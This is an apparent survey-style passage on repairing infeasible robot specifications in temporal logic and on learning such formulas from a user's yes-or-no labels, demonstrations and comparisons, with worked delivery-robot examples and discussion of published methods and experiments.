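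Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with a target success rate of 0.95. The short route passes through rooms with lava, and a longer one avoids them. The short route required a success rate of 0.97 in crossing the upper lava room, but the agent stalled at 0.88. The program then switched to the longer route and required 0.99 on each of its five subtasks, which gives an overall rate of about 0.951 (0.99⁵). The trained system met the target.

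The weak point is the program's estimate of the highest success rate a subtask can reach. Once a subtask has been trained for the maximum number of steps, 500,000 in this test, the program treats the latest measured success rate as that limit. Neary and colleagues attribute the 0.88 to random slips, which spoil 10% of the robot's actions. But when they repeated the experiment with an agent that saw only images of its immediate surroundings, it reached 0.94 on the same subtask. The original agent knew its exact position and direction, so its best possible policy was at least as good. The slips alone therefore probably don't explain the 0.88, and chance is also an unlikely explanation because each figure comes from 300 test runs. The image-based agent used a different neural network, which may have made the difference.

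Neither agent reached 0.97, so nobody knows whether that figure was attainable. The mistake, if it was one, did little harm because another route existed. Without that route, the program would have reported the problem as infeasible.

With a success rate of 0.94 in the lava room, the image-based agent had a predicted overall success rate of 0.91 on the short route, four percentage points below the target. The program could not lower the target itself, but a user content with 0.90 could have done so and kept the short route. If every training budget runs out, Neary and colleagues suggest changing δ, allowing more training or splitting the task further. (They write of lowering δ, but δ is the permitted failure rate, so raising it makes the target easier.) It makes sense to try more training first, because it may show that the target was feasible, whereas raising δ means accepting a higher failure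 rate.

### Changing the robot instead of the task

In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) keep the task and change the robot's skills. A skill is a ready-made movement that starts in, passes through and ends in known regions. Their program looks for a way to combine skills that works whatever the people and objects around the robot do. If there is none, it proposes a change to a skill and tries to build the new movement. If it can't, it rules out that change and looks for another.

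In one demonstration, a Baxter robot arm had to move a block back and forth between two regions without passing through the middle, but it couldn't do this with its existing skills. The program first proposed going around the back, but the arm would have hit the robot's torso. It then proposed going around the front, which worked.

Failing to build a movement, like a failed training run, does not necessarily mean that the movement is impossible. In a test with a wheeled robot, the program abandoned one proposal because training had not produced a valid movement for more than 90% of the start and end points. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit report that training failed under their current settings, so other settings might have worked. The program found a different repair. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) uses a similar cycle of proposals and physical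 checks when a robot's assumptions about its surroundings turn out to be false.

Other repair methods add assumptions about the environment, such as "nobody closes the door". This loosens the specification without changing the wording of the robot's requirements. The specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot meets its requirements", so a run in which somebody closes the door now counts as acceptable whatever the robot does. A user who reads only the list of requirements would miss the change.

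### The smallest revision

If the robot can't change and the target can't be met another way, the specification has to change. Kim and colleagues look for the smallest change that makes the task feasible. They start from a specification automaton, which checks which facts hold at each step and moves between states when a condition is met, such as "at the desk and not in the lab". Their program can only delete parts of these conditions. Deleting "not in the lab" lets the automaton make that move even when the robot is in the lab. Deletions can only loosen the specification, because the automaton still accepts everything it accepted before. The size of a revision is the number of deleted parts, counted separately for each transition.

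To find a small revision, the program builds the graph of locations and automaton states, including the moves that the draft blocks, and marks each blocked move with the deletions that would unblock it. The tasks in this work run forever, so the program looks for a path to an accepting state and a loop back to that state that together require as few deletions as possible.

Ordinary shortest-path search can miss the smallest revision because each deletion counts only once, even if several steps on a route require it. Suppose one route to a junction requires deleting A and B, and another requires deleting A and C, so both need two deletions. If the road beyond the junction requires deleting C and D, the first route needs four deletions in total and the second only three. An algorithm that keeps only one route to each junction may already have discarded the second. Kim and colleagues proved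 that finding the smallest revision is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

Their practical algorithm is a variant of Dijkstra's that accepts this flaw. It always finds a workable revision if one exists, but not always a small one. They constructed a family of graphs in which three deletions are enough, but the number the algorithm makes grows without limit as the graphs get larger. On random problems it did far better, never making more than a third more deletions than necessary. At the largest size in this comparison, it took about 2 seconds on average, while exhaustive search took 36 minutes. However, the comparison covers only problems that exhaustive search finished within eight hours, which was 137 out of 200 at that size. The largest revision in those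 137 had 5 deletions, whereas the algorithm's largest across all 200 had 30, so the comparison gives little evidence of how close to optimal the algorithm is on the hard problems.

For the fast robot with the safety margin, the algorithm removed one transition's requirement to be in area 4, so the robot skips that area. This is one of three minimal revisions. A user might prefer that the robot visit area 4 and cut through area 2 on the way home.

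Even a single deletion can be hard to explain. In a larger test, a robot had to gather data at three locations in a fixed order and upload it. After about 16 minutes, the algorithm proposed deleting one of the locations, g3, from a transition. The original formula mentioned g3 many times, and Kim and colleagues had to modify their translation software to trace the deletion back to the formula. The deletion corresponded to two parts of it, one about the order of visits and the other about gathering new data after an upload.

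Signal temporal logic formulas contain numbers, so the size of a change can also be measured by how far it moves a number. In the earlier example, a robot had to stay within 10 metres of a router. If the best possible run strays to 12 metres, changing 10 to 12 is the smallest loosening of that limit that makes the task feasible. A method that counts deletions would remove the limit altogether.

### Breaking the cheapest rules

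Counting deletions gives "stay out of the stairwell" and "stay out of the lab" equal weight. It also doesn't measure how long the robot breaks a rule. Once "not in the lab" is deleted from a transition, the robot can use that transition in the lab any number of times without increasing the count. Least-violating planning addresses both problems by keeping all the rules, ranking them and looking for the run that breaks them least.

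*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) applies this to a car whose lane is blocked. The most important rule is to stay off the sidewalk, followed by not crossing a solid centre line. The lowest class contains two rules, driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line. The planner multiplies the time spent breaking a rule by the rule's weight, except that each line crossing counts once however long it takes. It adds up the violations within each class and compares the classes in order of importance. A plan with scores of (0, 1, 25.2) therefore beats one with (0, 2, 48.1). It would also beat (0, 2, 0), because no amount of driving in the wrong direction outweighs a second crossing of a solid line. The planner may break any rule to reach the destination, but it never drops the destination itself,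 as minimal revision dropped area 4.

The weights within a class can determine what the car does. In one simulation, two obstacles blocked the right lane, and each dotted-line crossing had a weight of 10. Staying in the wrong lane between the obstacles scored 84.1 and returning to the right lane scored 87.4, so the car chose the lower score and stayed. Returning adds two crossings, so a weight of 8 would have reversed the decision. Reyes Castro and colleagues chose 10 to discourage frequent lane changes, but a driver could reasonably choose 8.

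A planner can also break a rule just because it hasn't searched long enough. In another simulation, the best plan after 60 seconds had a violation score of 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route with a score of 1.6. A car that had to leave after one minute would have broken a rule it could have kept almost entirely.

The team also ran the planner on a golf cart on a Singapore campus, where the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned. More recent work on ranked rules includes *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). Tumova and colleagues describe a related approach, weighted signal temporal logic, which lets an author mark some parts of the formula itself as more important than others.

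### Why a person has to choose

Loosening always admits something the draft ruled out, and the draft may be the only written record of what the person wants.

Suppose the delivery robot must bring a parcel to the office within four steps of picking it up and must never enter the lab. The route through the lab takes four steps, and the route around it takes six. The user can make the task feasible with a single change, either extending the deadline to six steps or lifting the ban on the lab. Someone with a delicate experiment in the lab would extend the deadline, while someone waiting for urgent medicine might lift the ban. The formula and the robot's failed runs contain no information about the experiment or the medicine.

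A person can supply this information in advance by ranking the requirements. In later work that Kim and colleagues describe, Kim and Fainekos give each fact a preference level and minimise either the sum of the deleted facts' levels or the highest level among them. Someone still has to provide the levels, unless a program learns them from the person's behaviour.

The alternative is to let the person choose after seeing the possible repairs. Kim and colleagues recommend that a robot propose several feasible plans close to the user's request, but their algorithm returns only one. Their experiments measure its speed and the number of deletions, not whether users would accept the result. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (Pacheck, James and colleagues, 2022) builds on programs that suggested several new skills and let the user decide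 which to try. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's integrated system makes that decision automatically, although users can restrict in advance which parts of a skill may change.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, compute a set of options for a related problem. Their program keeps the safety rules fixed, learns the rest of the task from demonstrations and returns a Pareto front, the set of strategies for which reducing the robot's use of energy or other resources would worsen the match with the demonstrated preferences. For an infeasible specification, a similar set could contain one sample run for each minimal revision. For the delivery robot, the user would compare a six-step run around the lab with a four-step run through it.

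## How can a person's yes-or-no judgements correct a logical formula?

Someone who cannot read a temporal logic formula can usually look at one run of the robot and decide whether it is acceptable. Each answer rules out every formula that classifies the run the other way. About twenty answers can single out one formula among millions if a program chooses the runs well, the answers are correct, and the formula is short.

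### What a program can ask

Dana Angluin showed in 1987 how a program can learn a finite automaton by questioning a teacher who knows it. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, apply her two kinds of question to LTLf formulas. In a membership query, the program presents one trace and asks whether the target formula accepts it. In an equivalence query, the program presents a whole formula and asks whether it is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The aim is exact learning, where the program ends with a formula that accepts precisely the same traces as the target.

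A non-expert can answer membership queries, but equivalence queries require more skill. For example, the formula G(pickup → F X deliver) requires every pickup to be followed by a delivery at some later step, but it lets the robot pick up two parcels before delivering. To answer an equivalence query about this formula, the delivery robot's user would have to notice the problem and write down a trace that shows it. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, observe that people can easily demonstrate a task but get confused when asked to demonstrate how not to do it.

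A learner needs examples of bad runs. The draft G(pickup → F deliver) accepts every run that the user would accept, so good deliveries alone cannot show that it is too permissive. Membership queries provide bad runs because the program generates them and the user only has to reject them.

Earlier learners for temporal logic differed widely in what they required of people. Camacho and McIlraith's active learner finds the smallest formula that fits the examples so far and presents it to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the teacher gives a counterexample, the learner adds it to the examples and repeats the process, so the teacher has to judge a formula in every round. Linard and Tůmová, in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), use both membership and equivalence queries but direct them to the system under test, not to a person. A master's thesis proposal from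 KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, suggested adding a human expert to Linard and Tůmová's learner and measuring whether this helps.

LtlTalk, a tool by Gavran and colleagues, came closest to using only yes-or-no judgements. The user types a command such as "take one red item from (7, 4)" and steers a simulated robot through it once. The program generates a short list of formulas that fit the demonstration and the words. It then builds a small scene in which the robot's behaviour fits only one of the two most likely formulas, and the user says whether that behaviour matches the command. If the robot picks up a green item and the user says no, the program removes "pick up any item" from the list. If the robot takes only one of two red items and the user says yes, it also removes "pick up every red item".

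In 50 runs on ten tasks, Gavran and colleagues recovered the intended formula 38 times, with an average of 2.4 questions. Before any questions, the correct formula was on the list of five candidates in 38 runs but ranked first in only 15. The questions therefore seem to have identified the correct formula whenever it was on the list, but they could not recover it when it was missing. For "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", LtlTalk returned a formula that required the two pickups in that order, even after the team raised the limit on formula size enough to allow the correct one. The correct formula also fitted the demonstration but never appeared on the list.

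### Keeping every candidate

Roy and Huang keep every formula up to a given size that fits the answers so far, instead of using the short list.

1. The user labels some starting traces as acceptable or not. The experiments used ten.
2. The program enumerates formulas from small to large and keeps those that agree with all the labels. These form the version space, and the smallest becomes the working hypothesis.
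3. The program picks another formula from the version space as a rival and looks for a distinguishing trace, one that the hypothesis and the rival classify differently.
4. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise the user labels the trace. The program discards every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
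6. The program stops when it can no longer find a remaining formula that differs from the hypothesis.

These comparisons replace the equivalence query, which would ask the user whether the hypothesis is exactly right. The program checks the hypothesis against every other formula not yet ruled out and asks the user only about single traces.

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, with a negated fact such as ¬pickup counted as one node. The delivery draft has size 5, and the intended formula, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), has size 7.

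Roy and Huang followed one run of the learner on this example, with a simulated user. The user first accepts {pickup}; {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}. The draft accepts both, so the rejection eliminates it. Some questions later, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver) and the rival is the intended formula. The program finds the trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}, which the hypothesis accepts. The user rejects it because of the second pickup, so the intended formula replaces the hypothesis. No remaining formula can displace the intended one, and the program returns it after 16 labels, including the two at the start.

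The program can use formula progression to find a distinguishing trace. After each step of a trace, this method rewrites the formula as a condition on the remaining steps. It works as follows for the two formulas above.

| Step just read | What the hypothesis still requires | What the intended formula still requires |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup} | A delivery, and the original rule from here on | A delivery before any further pickup, and the original rule from here on |
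| {pickup} | The same as before | Something impossible, since the robot has already picked up again |
| {deliver} | Only the original rule | Something impossible |

If the trace ends here, the hypothesis accepts it and the intended formula rejects it. The program searches all one-step traces, then all two-step traces and so on, so it finds a shortest distinguishing trace, which also gives the user less to look at. The search always ends because only finitely many rewritten formulas can arise from any pair. In practice, the program first scans a pool of up to 5,000 short traces, and most comparisons end there.

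### Hints in ordinary language

A yes-or-no label doesn't include a reason, so Roy and Huang's program can prompt the user for one at two levels. At Level 1, the user says what type of thing is wrong or answers "unsure". At Level 2, the user names the events involved.

| Type | Level 1 question | Level 2 question | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired behaviour | Does anything happen that should not? | Which event, and when? | G ¬a |
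| Missing behaviour | Is something required missing? | Which event, and when is it required? | G(b → F a) |
| Ordering | Do any events happen in the wrong order? | Which events, and in what order? | F(a ∧ F b) |
| Completion | Is any task left unfinished? | Which task, and what would complete it? | F a |
| Repetition | Does some event occur too often or too rarely? | Which one, and should it occur more or less? | G F a |

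In the delivery example, the user answers that a delivery after a pickup is missing, which translates into the draft formula G(pickup → F deliver). The program treats this draft as a requirement that every acceptable run meets, rather than as the final answer, and searches first among formulas at least as strict. The learner needed 16 labels with this hint and 20 without it. Roy and Huang assume that something else, such as a language model, translates the user's sentence correctly.

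The program can use a Level 1 hint for ranking or for pruning. When ranking, it compares formulas of the hinted type first but keeps the others. When pruning, it searches only the hinted type at first, and widens the search if no formula of that type fits the labels. In the experiments, the program always uses Level 2 hints for pruning.

Pruning is risky because ordinary answers don't always match the learner's categories. Suppose the user has accepted {pickup}; {deliver} and rejected {pickup, deliver}, then says that pickups happen "too often", meaning that the robot shouldn't collect a second parcel before delivering the first. In the table, "too often" stands only for formulas of the type G F a. On a finite trace, such a formula constrains only the last step. One of them, G F ¬pickup, fits both labels, since the accepted trace doesn't end with a pickup and the rejected one does. The program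 would then stay with this type of formula and never reach the user's rule. With ranking, the same answer would at most make a few questions less useful.

### What the learner is guaranteed to find

Roy and Huang prove that their learner ends with a formula equivalent to the target under these conditions:

- The target, or a formula equivalent to it, is among those that the program enumerates.
- The user labels every trace as the target does.
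- The program can find a distinguishing trace for any two formulas that aren't equivalent.
- It compares the hypothesis with every rival, within its allowance of comparisons.
- It doesn't prune with hints. (Pruning is safe if every hint is correct.)

A correct label never contradicts the target, so the target stays in the version space. Every question eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with all formulas equivalent to the one eliminated, so the questions must end. When they do, all the remaining formulas, including the target, are equivalent to the hypothesis.

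By the same argument, the number of questions after the starting traces is at most one fewer than the number of non-equivalent formulas in the class. When the class has millions of formulas, this limit doesn't help predict how many questions will be needed. In practice, one answer usually eliminates a large share of the version space, because many formulas tend to misjudge the same trace.

A related theorem covers learning in an environment, where the program shows only traces that the robot could produce. The learner then finds a formula that agrees with the target on those traces. In the Taxi environment, where a simulated cab has to deliver a passenger, "eventually deliver" and "eventually carry the passenger, then deliver" are the same task, because the cab can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. The difference between such formulas is harmless until the environment changes. For example,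 if the delivery robot's gripper holds only one parcel, no feasible run contains two pickups in a row, so the learner may return a formula that allows them even though the target forbids them. With a bigger gripper, the robot could then make two pickups in a row without violating the learned formula.

Free traces, which can contain any sequence of facts, avoid that problem, but the user may have to judge a run that makes no physical sense, such as one with a pickup and a delivery in the same instant. The program treats her answer as decisive even then. Restricting questions to feasible traces requires a model of the environment, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. The program can instead search random runs for traces to ask about, but failing to find one that distinguishes two formulas doesn't prove that the formulas agree.

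### What the experiments found

Roy and Huang tested the learner in 5,540 runs on 36 target formulas, 20 with free traces and 16 in four small simulated environments with 62 to 154 states each. A program with access to the target stood in for the user and made no mistakes. When the learner compared every rival and had no hints, it identified the target in every run, as the theorem predicts. For free traces, it needed 16.2 labels on average, made up of the ten it started with and 6.2 more.

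In the environments, the program needed 12.5 labels, which the paper counts as 2.5 beyond the starting ten. The 2.5 is probably too low. Some of the program's runs used only five labels in total, so the ten random starting runs must have included repeats that counted once, and the program must often have asked more than 2.5 further questions.

Longer formulas take more questions. For free traces, the average rose from 10.6 labels at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7, where one run took 32. At size 7, the program generated 3.9 million formulas on average and up to 5.1 million. If each answer ruled out half the formulas, it would take about 22 labels to narrow 3.9 million down to one, which is close to the average of 20.9. This comparison is loose because many of the formulas are equivalent.

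The team also tried a shortcut in which the program compares the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. The results depended heavily on how the program ranked the rivals.

| Rivals compared first | Targets found, free traces (of 100 runs) | Targets found, environments (of 80 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92 | 40 |
| Closest to the hypothesis in behaviour | 64 | 40 |
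| Farthest from the hypothesis in behaviour | 100 | 41 |
| Those whose trace splits the version space most evenly | 100 | 64 |

The learner can stop too early if it compares the hypothesis with only its three closest rivals. These are the hardest to tell apart from the hypothesis, but they are often equivalent to it, so none of the three comparisons produces a question. In environments, where many formulas coincide on the feasible traces, a full comparison had to discard about 300 equivalent rivals per run. These checks took computing time but no effort from the user. The full comparison asked at most 3.8 more questions on average than this shortcut, so there is little reason to take the shortcut when the formula must capture what a person intends.

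Correct hints saved about two labels on average. Pruning with Level 1 hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments, a saving of 16% in the latter. On targets for which a Level 2 hint existed, those hints reduced it from 16.0 to 14.1 and from 13.7 to 11.9, respectively. However, these counts exclude the hint questions, and a user who answers at both levels answers at least two. The simulated user also always gave the strongest true hint that the learner's templates allowed, which a person might not. These figures are therefore weak evidence that hints save effort, except where one hint replaces several labels, as in the delivery example.

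Incorrect hints did not harm the full comparison when the program used them for ranking. When it pruned with incorrect Level 1 hints, it found the target in only 74 of 100 runs with free traces and 43 of 80 runs in environments. Pruning with incorrect Level 2 hints reduced success to 58 of 100 runs with free traces. Some of those failures hardly matter, because Roy and Huang count a formula as wrong even if it differs from the target only on the empty trace, in which nothing happens.

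### When the formula is too long

The experiments assumed that the user's formula was at most one node smaller than the program's size limit. A real user wouldn't know the size of a formula she can't write, and raising the limit to be safe takes much more time and memory, because the number of formulas grows about eightfold with each extra node. Raising the limit from 8 to 9 increased the run time from 8.8 seconds, including start-up, to 70 seconds, and the larger run used 3.4 gigabytes of memory for 31 million formulas.

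Earlier learners used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, to find formulas that fit the labels. Roy and Huang built a version of their learner that works this way. It uses much less memory at the larger limits, but it took 22.4 seconds, compared with 8.8 for enumeration. The same formula can have many encodings, and the solver has to exclude each one separately. With a limit of 9, the solver found the right formula within ten minutes in all eight runs, but it finished ruling out alternatives in only two.

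Size 7 is small, since the intended delivery formula already reaches it, and adding the clause F pickup to rule out an idle robot brings the size to 10. At eightfold growth per node, the program would have to enumerate around 250 million formulas, although there would be fewer with the robot's two facts than with the three used in the tests. Learning the two clauses separately would keep each formula small, but the user's "no" applies to the whole run and wouldn't show which clause the run had broken, though a Level 2 hint might.

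If the target formula is not in the class the learner searches, the learner does not detect the problem. It returns a formula that agrees with every label but differs from the user's intention on some case the user was not asked to judge.

### When an answer is wrong

People mislabel runs, especially ones that look alike. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. For 32 answers, the most that any run with free traces needed, the chance is 48%.

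A single wrong label eliminates the intended formula, because the program permanently discards any formula that disagrees with a label. Suppose the user glances at {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}, sees a delivery at the end and mistakenly says yes. The program discards the intended formula and keeps G(pickup → F X deliver). If the user later rejects {pickup}; { }; {pickup}; {deliver}, the program discards that formula too and searches for a rule that allows two pickups in consecutive steps but not with a pause between them.

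The procedure doesn't detect the error at this point. The hypothesis and the rival always disagree about the trace the user is judging, so one of them agrees with her whatever she answers. The version space therefore can't become empty during the questioning, however contradictory her answers are as an expression of what she wants. Labelling some new runs at the end might reveal the error, but in the experiments random runs rarely exposed a wrong formula.

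Roy and Huang leave noisy labels to future work, but methods for learning formulas from a fixed set of examples already tolerate some errors. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim et al., 2019) introduces BayesLTL, which assigns probabilities to formulas that separate two sets of traces, and reports accurate results from noisy data. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) cites another approach, based on MaxSAT. Its solver satisfies as many constraints as it can when it can't satisfy them all, so the approach can keep a formula that disagrees with a few labels.

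A learner that chooses its own questions could use the Bayesian idea by lowering a formula's weight when an answer contradicts it, instead of deleting the formula. With an assumed error rate of 2%, each answer would multiply a formula's weight by 0.98 if the two agree and by 0.02 if they don't. One wrong answer to a question that separates the target formula from a rival would put the target 49 to 1 behind, and two correct answers to other questions that separate the pair would then put it 49 to 1 ahead. The user would have to answer more questions, because a single answer would no longer rule out a formula.

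A simpler method is to repeat the questions. If the program asked each of the 16 questions twice, and a third time when the answers differed, the user would give about 33 answers on average. The chance of accepting any wrong answer would fall from 28% to about 2%. But this works only for slips. A user who misunderstands the display, or who hasn't noticed that the second step involves a different parcel, will give the same wrong answer each time.

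### Starting from a draft

Roy and Huang's learner starts from labelled traces, without a draft specification to correct, and its first guesses can be far from anything a person would write. In the delivery example, the smallest formula that fits the two starting labels is ¬deliver, "no delivery at the first step". If the user stopped there, she would have a formula unrelated to her request. If the program had started from her draft and corrected it as she answered, she would at least have her own rule with some faults removed.

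Tumova and colleagues distinguish between writing a specification and learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. Correcting a written draft with yes-or-no labels combines the two methods. Such a draft could be used at three points in Roy and Huang's procedure.

The draft formula could be the first hypothesis. The theorem would still hold, because it doesn't depend on where the search starts. The questions would also become easier to interpret, because each answer that contradicts the draft would show whether to tighten or loosen it. In the delivery example, the user's "no" to {pickup, deliver} would rule out the draft, so after that it would help only if the program also used it to decide where to look next.

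The program could also start its search with formulas a few edits away from the draft. Searching only those formulas might let it find ones of size 10 or more, but it would miss the target if the draft were badly wrong.

The program could instead use the draft as a boundary and search only among stricter versions of it. Roy and Huang have in effect tested this, because a correct Level 2 hint is a formula that accepts everything the target accepts and more. In the delivery example, the hint is the draft itself. The reduction of about two labels is a fair estimate of how much a slightly too permissive draft would help their learner. Their incorrect Level 2 hints correspond to drafts that reject something the user wants, and these often led the learner to a wrong formula. The over-strict draft G(pickup → X deliver) would cause the same problem for the delivery robot. The program would search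 only among rules that require delivery at the next step, and as long as one of them fitted the labels, it would never try a rule that allows the slower deliveries the user would have accepted.

Other work gives the learner something like a draft. Gavran and colleagues start from the user's command. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) combines a description in ordinary language with a few demonstrations and questions to the user. In specification sketching, which *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) cites, a person writes part of a formula and leaves gaps for the program to fill. Unlike a faulty draft, whose author believed all of it, a sketch marks where its author is unsure.

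A user rarely knows whether her draft is too strict or too permissive, so using it to order the search is safer than using it to exclude anything. With ranking, the full comparison found every target even when the hint was wrong, and the average number of labels changed by no more than 3%.

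## What can demonstrations and comparisons add?

When a user steers the delivery robot through a task, she gives an example of a run she accepts, as she does when she answers yes to a membership query. But she also chose that run from all those the robot could have made. If she delivers each parcel before collecting the next, five times in a row, she probably does so on purpose. Comparisons instead show which of two acceptable runs she prefers.

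### From good runs to a formula

Good runs alone cannot show that a formula is too permissive, as the delivery draft is. In the extreme case, every demonstration satisfies the formula "true", so a learner that searches for the smallest formula that fits would stop there and never reach the stricter rule the user intends.

Bayes' rule offers a way out by ranking formulas according to

P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(φ) × P(demonstrations | φ).

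The prior, P(φ), is the plausibility of the formula φ before any demonstrations. The likelihood, P(demonstrations | φ), is the probability that a user with φ in mind would produce those demonstrations. Two formulas that both fit the demonstrations can have very different likelihoods.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, derive a likelihood that depends on how much better than chance the demonstrator did. Suppose s out of n demonstrations satisfy a formula, a share of p = s/n, and a robot that acts at random satisfies it with probability q. Apart from a factor that is the same for every formula, the likelihood is

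(p/q)^s × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − s).

With invented values of q and five demonstrations that satisfy all three formulas, the results are as follows.

| Formula | Satisfied by random runs (q) | Likelihood factor |
|---|---|---|
| true | 100% | 1 |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | 50% | 32 |
| G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) | 20% | 3,125 |

The formula that accepts everything gains nothing, because random runs satisfy it just as often as the user does. The runs favor the intended formula over the draft by almost 100 to 1. If the user mistakenly collects two parcels before delivering in one run, the draft still fits all five runs and keeps its factor of 32. The intended formula then fits only four, but its factor of 64 is still higher. A learner that permanently discards every formula that disagrees with a label would have discarded the intended one.

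The opposite of the intended formula, "break the rule at least once", also gets a factor of 3,125, because random runs satisfy it 80% of the time and the user never does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random runs do.

A likelihood that compares whole runs treats chance outcomes as part of the demonstrator's plan, even though she controls only her actions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a method that models her choices step by step. A compact encoding of the possible runs reduces the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run.

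### When strictness goes too far

A likelihood that rewards strict formulas can favor ones that are too strict. Random actions almost never satisfy a formula that accepts only the five demonstrated runs, so that formula gets a very high likelihood. The prior, or a limit on the formulas the program considers, has to counteract this.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) limits the formulas to three groups of clauses: facts that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. The prior includes each candidate clause from the first two groups with a fixed probability and draws the ordering at random. The delivery rule doesn't fit this template, because it imposes a new obligation after every pickup.

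Their likelihood assumes each clause has a 50% chance of being satisfied at random, instead of estimating that chance. A formula with N clauses therefore gets a factor of 2^N for every demonstration that satisfies it. If demonstrations satisfy both a three-clause formula and a one-clause formula, the likelihood favors the longer one by 4 to 1 after one demonstration and by 1,024 to 1 after five. A formula that a demonstration violates gets a tiny factor instead of zero. The inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the true ones in a synthetic domain and in a real task of setting a dinner table.

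Under the coin-toss assumption, demonstrations count as much in favour of "stay inside the building" as of "deliver to the office", even if the robot has no way out of the building. If a clause has a prior probability of 0.1, the odds of including it start at 1 to 9. They rise to 32 to 9 after five demonstrations that satisfy the clause, and to about 114 to 1 after ten. A redundant clause does no harm while the robot cannot leave, but it becomes a mistake if someone opens a door and wants the robot to go through it.

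Examples of bad runs have the opposite effect. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) extends the coin-toss calculation to runs that the teacher labels unacceptable. One of the two possible outcomes violates a one-clause formula, while seven of the eight possible outcomes violate a three-clause formula. A rejected run is therefore less surprising under the stricter formula and is weaker evidence for it.

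A program can also estimate how likely it is that demonstrations satisfy a clause by chance. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), the program first finds clauses that every demonstration satisfies, then checks them against examples generated without the person's specification. If 90% of those examples satisfy a clause, five demonstrations would all satisfy it by chance 59% of the time, compared with 0.03% if only 20% of the examples do.

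This check cannot filter out habits. A user may walk around the same side of a table far more often than chance would predict, because she always does, but she may not care which side the robot takes.

### Demonstrations with a safety rule

Watanabe and colleagues, whose sets of robot strategies came up earlier, learn the task itself as a probabilistic automaton. The automaton accepts or rejects each run and gives each accepted run a probability. They interpret this probability as preference, assuming that people demonstrate more often what they prefer. The algorithm arranges the demonstrations in a tree and merges states that have similar continuations, which lets the automaton accept runs that nobody demonstrated.

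With 1,000 sampled runs of an underwater mission, the algorithm recovered the structure of the true automaton exactly and every probability to within 0.02. The team also tried five demonstrations from the work of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in which a robot must avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry itself on a carpet first if it has been in water. The learned automaton correctly required the robot to reach the charger, and to visit the carpet first if it got wet. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that used the carpet happened to do this. Watanabe and colleagues observe that more demonstrations would remove this requirement if the user didn't intend it.

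A setting controls how readily the algorithm merges states. When the team raised it from 0.4 to 4, the learned automaton required only that the robot reach the charger and included no safety requirement. They then supplied a safety formula, which rules out a specification that accepts everything and stands in for an unlimited number of bad examples. They compared two ways to impose it.

The simpler way is to learn the automaton first, then delete unsafe transitions and rescale the remaining probabilities at each state. This can reverse a preference. Suppose the learned automaton takes the left route with probability 0.6 and the right route with probability 0.4. Half of the runs on the left end in lava, while the right route is safe. The safe run on the left therefore has probability 0.3, which makes it less likely than the right route. After deletion and rescaling, it has probability 0.6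 and the right route still has 0.4, so the left route is now more likely.

The other way labels each state in the tree with the corresponding state of the safety automaton and merges two states only if their labels match, so no merge can introduce an unsafe run. With the same five demonstrations, this produced a small automaton with an average probability error of 0.00007, while deletion afterwards produced one with 13 states and an average error of 0.00165.

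The safety formula in this test forbade lava. It also forbade charging after contact with water until the robot had reached the carpet or stayed off the charger for ten steps. These rules already covered most of what the five demonstrations were supposed to teach. The method guarantees that learning won't override the rules a user has written, but the user still has to think of them.

### When the recording or the teacher is wrong

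Sensor errors can also corrupt a demonstration. If the delivery sensor fails, the log contains {pickup}; { } although the user delivered the parcel. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* handles this by replacing each recorded trace with a group of traces that differ from it in at most k facts. With k = 1, the group for this log includes {pickup}; {deliver}. The input includes both good and bad runs, and the program looks for a small formula that classifies at least one trace in each group correctly. The formula is allowed to fail on a set fraction of the groups.

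Groups grow quickly with k. A trace with three facts and five steps has 16 versions for k = 1 and 121 for k = 2. A larger group also constrains the formula less, because the solver can choose whichever version fits a short formula.

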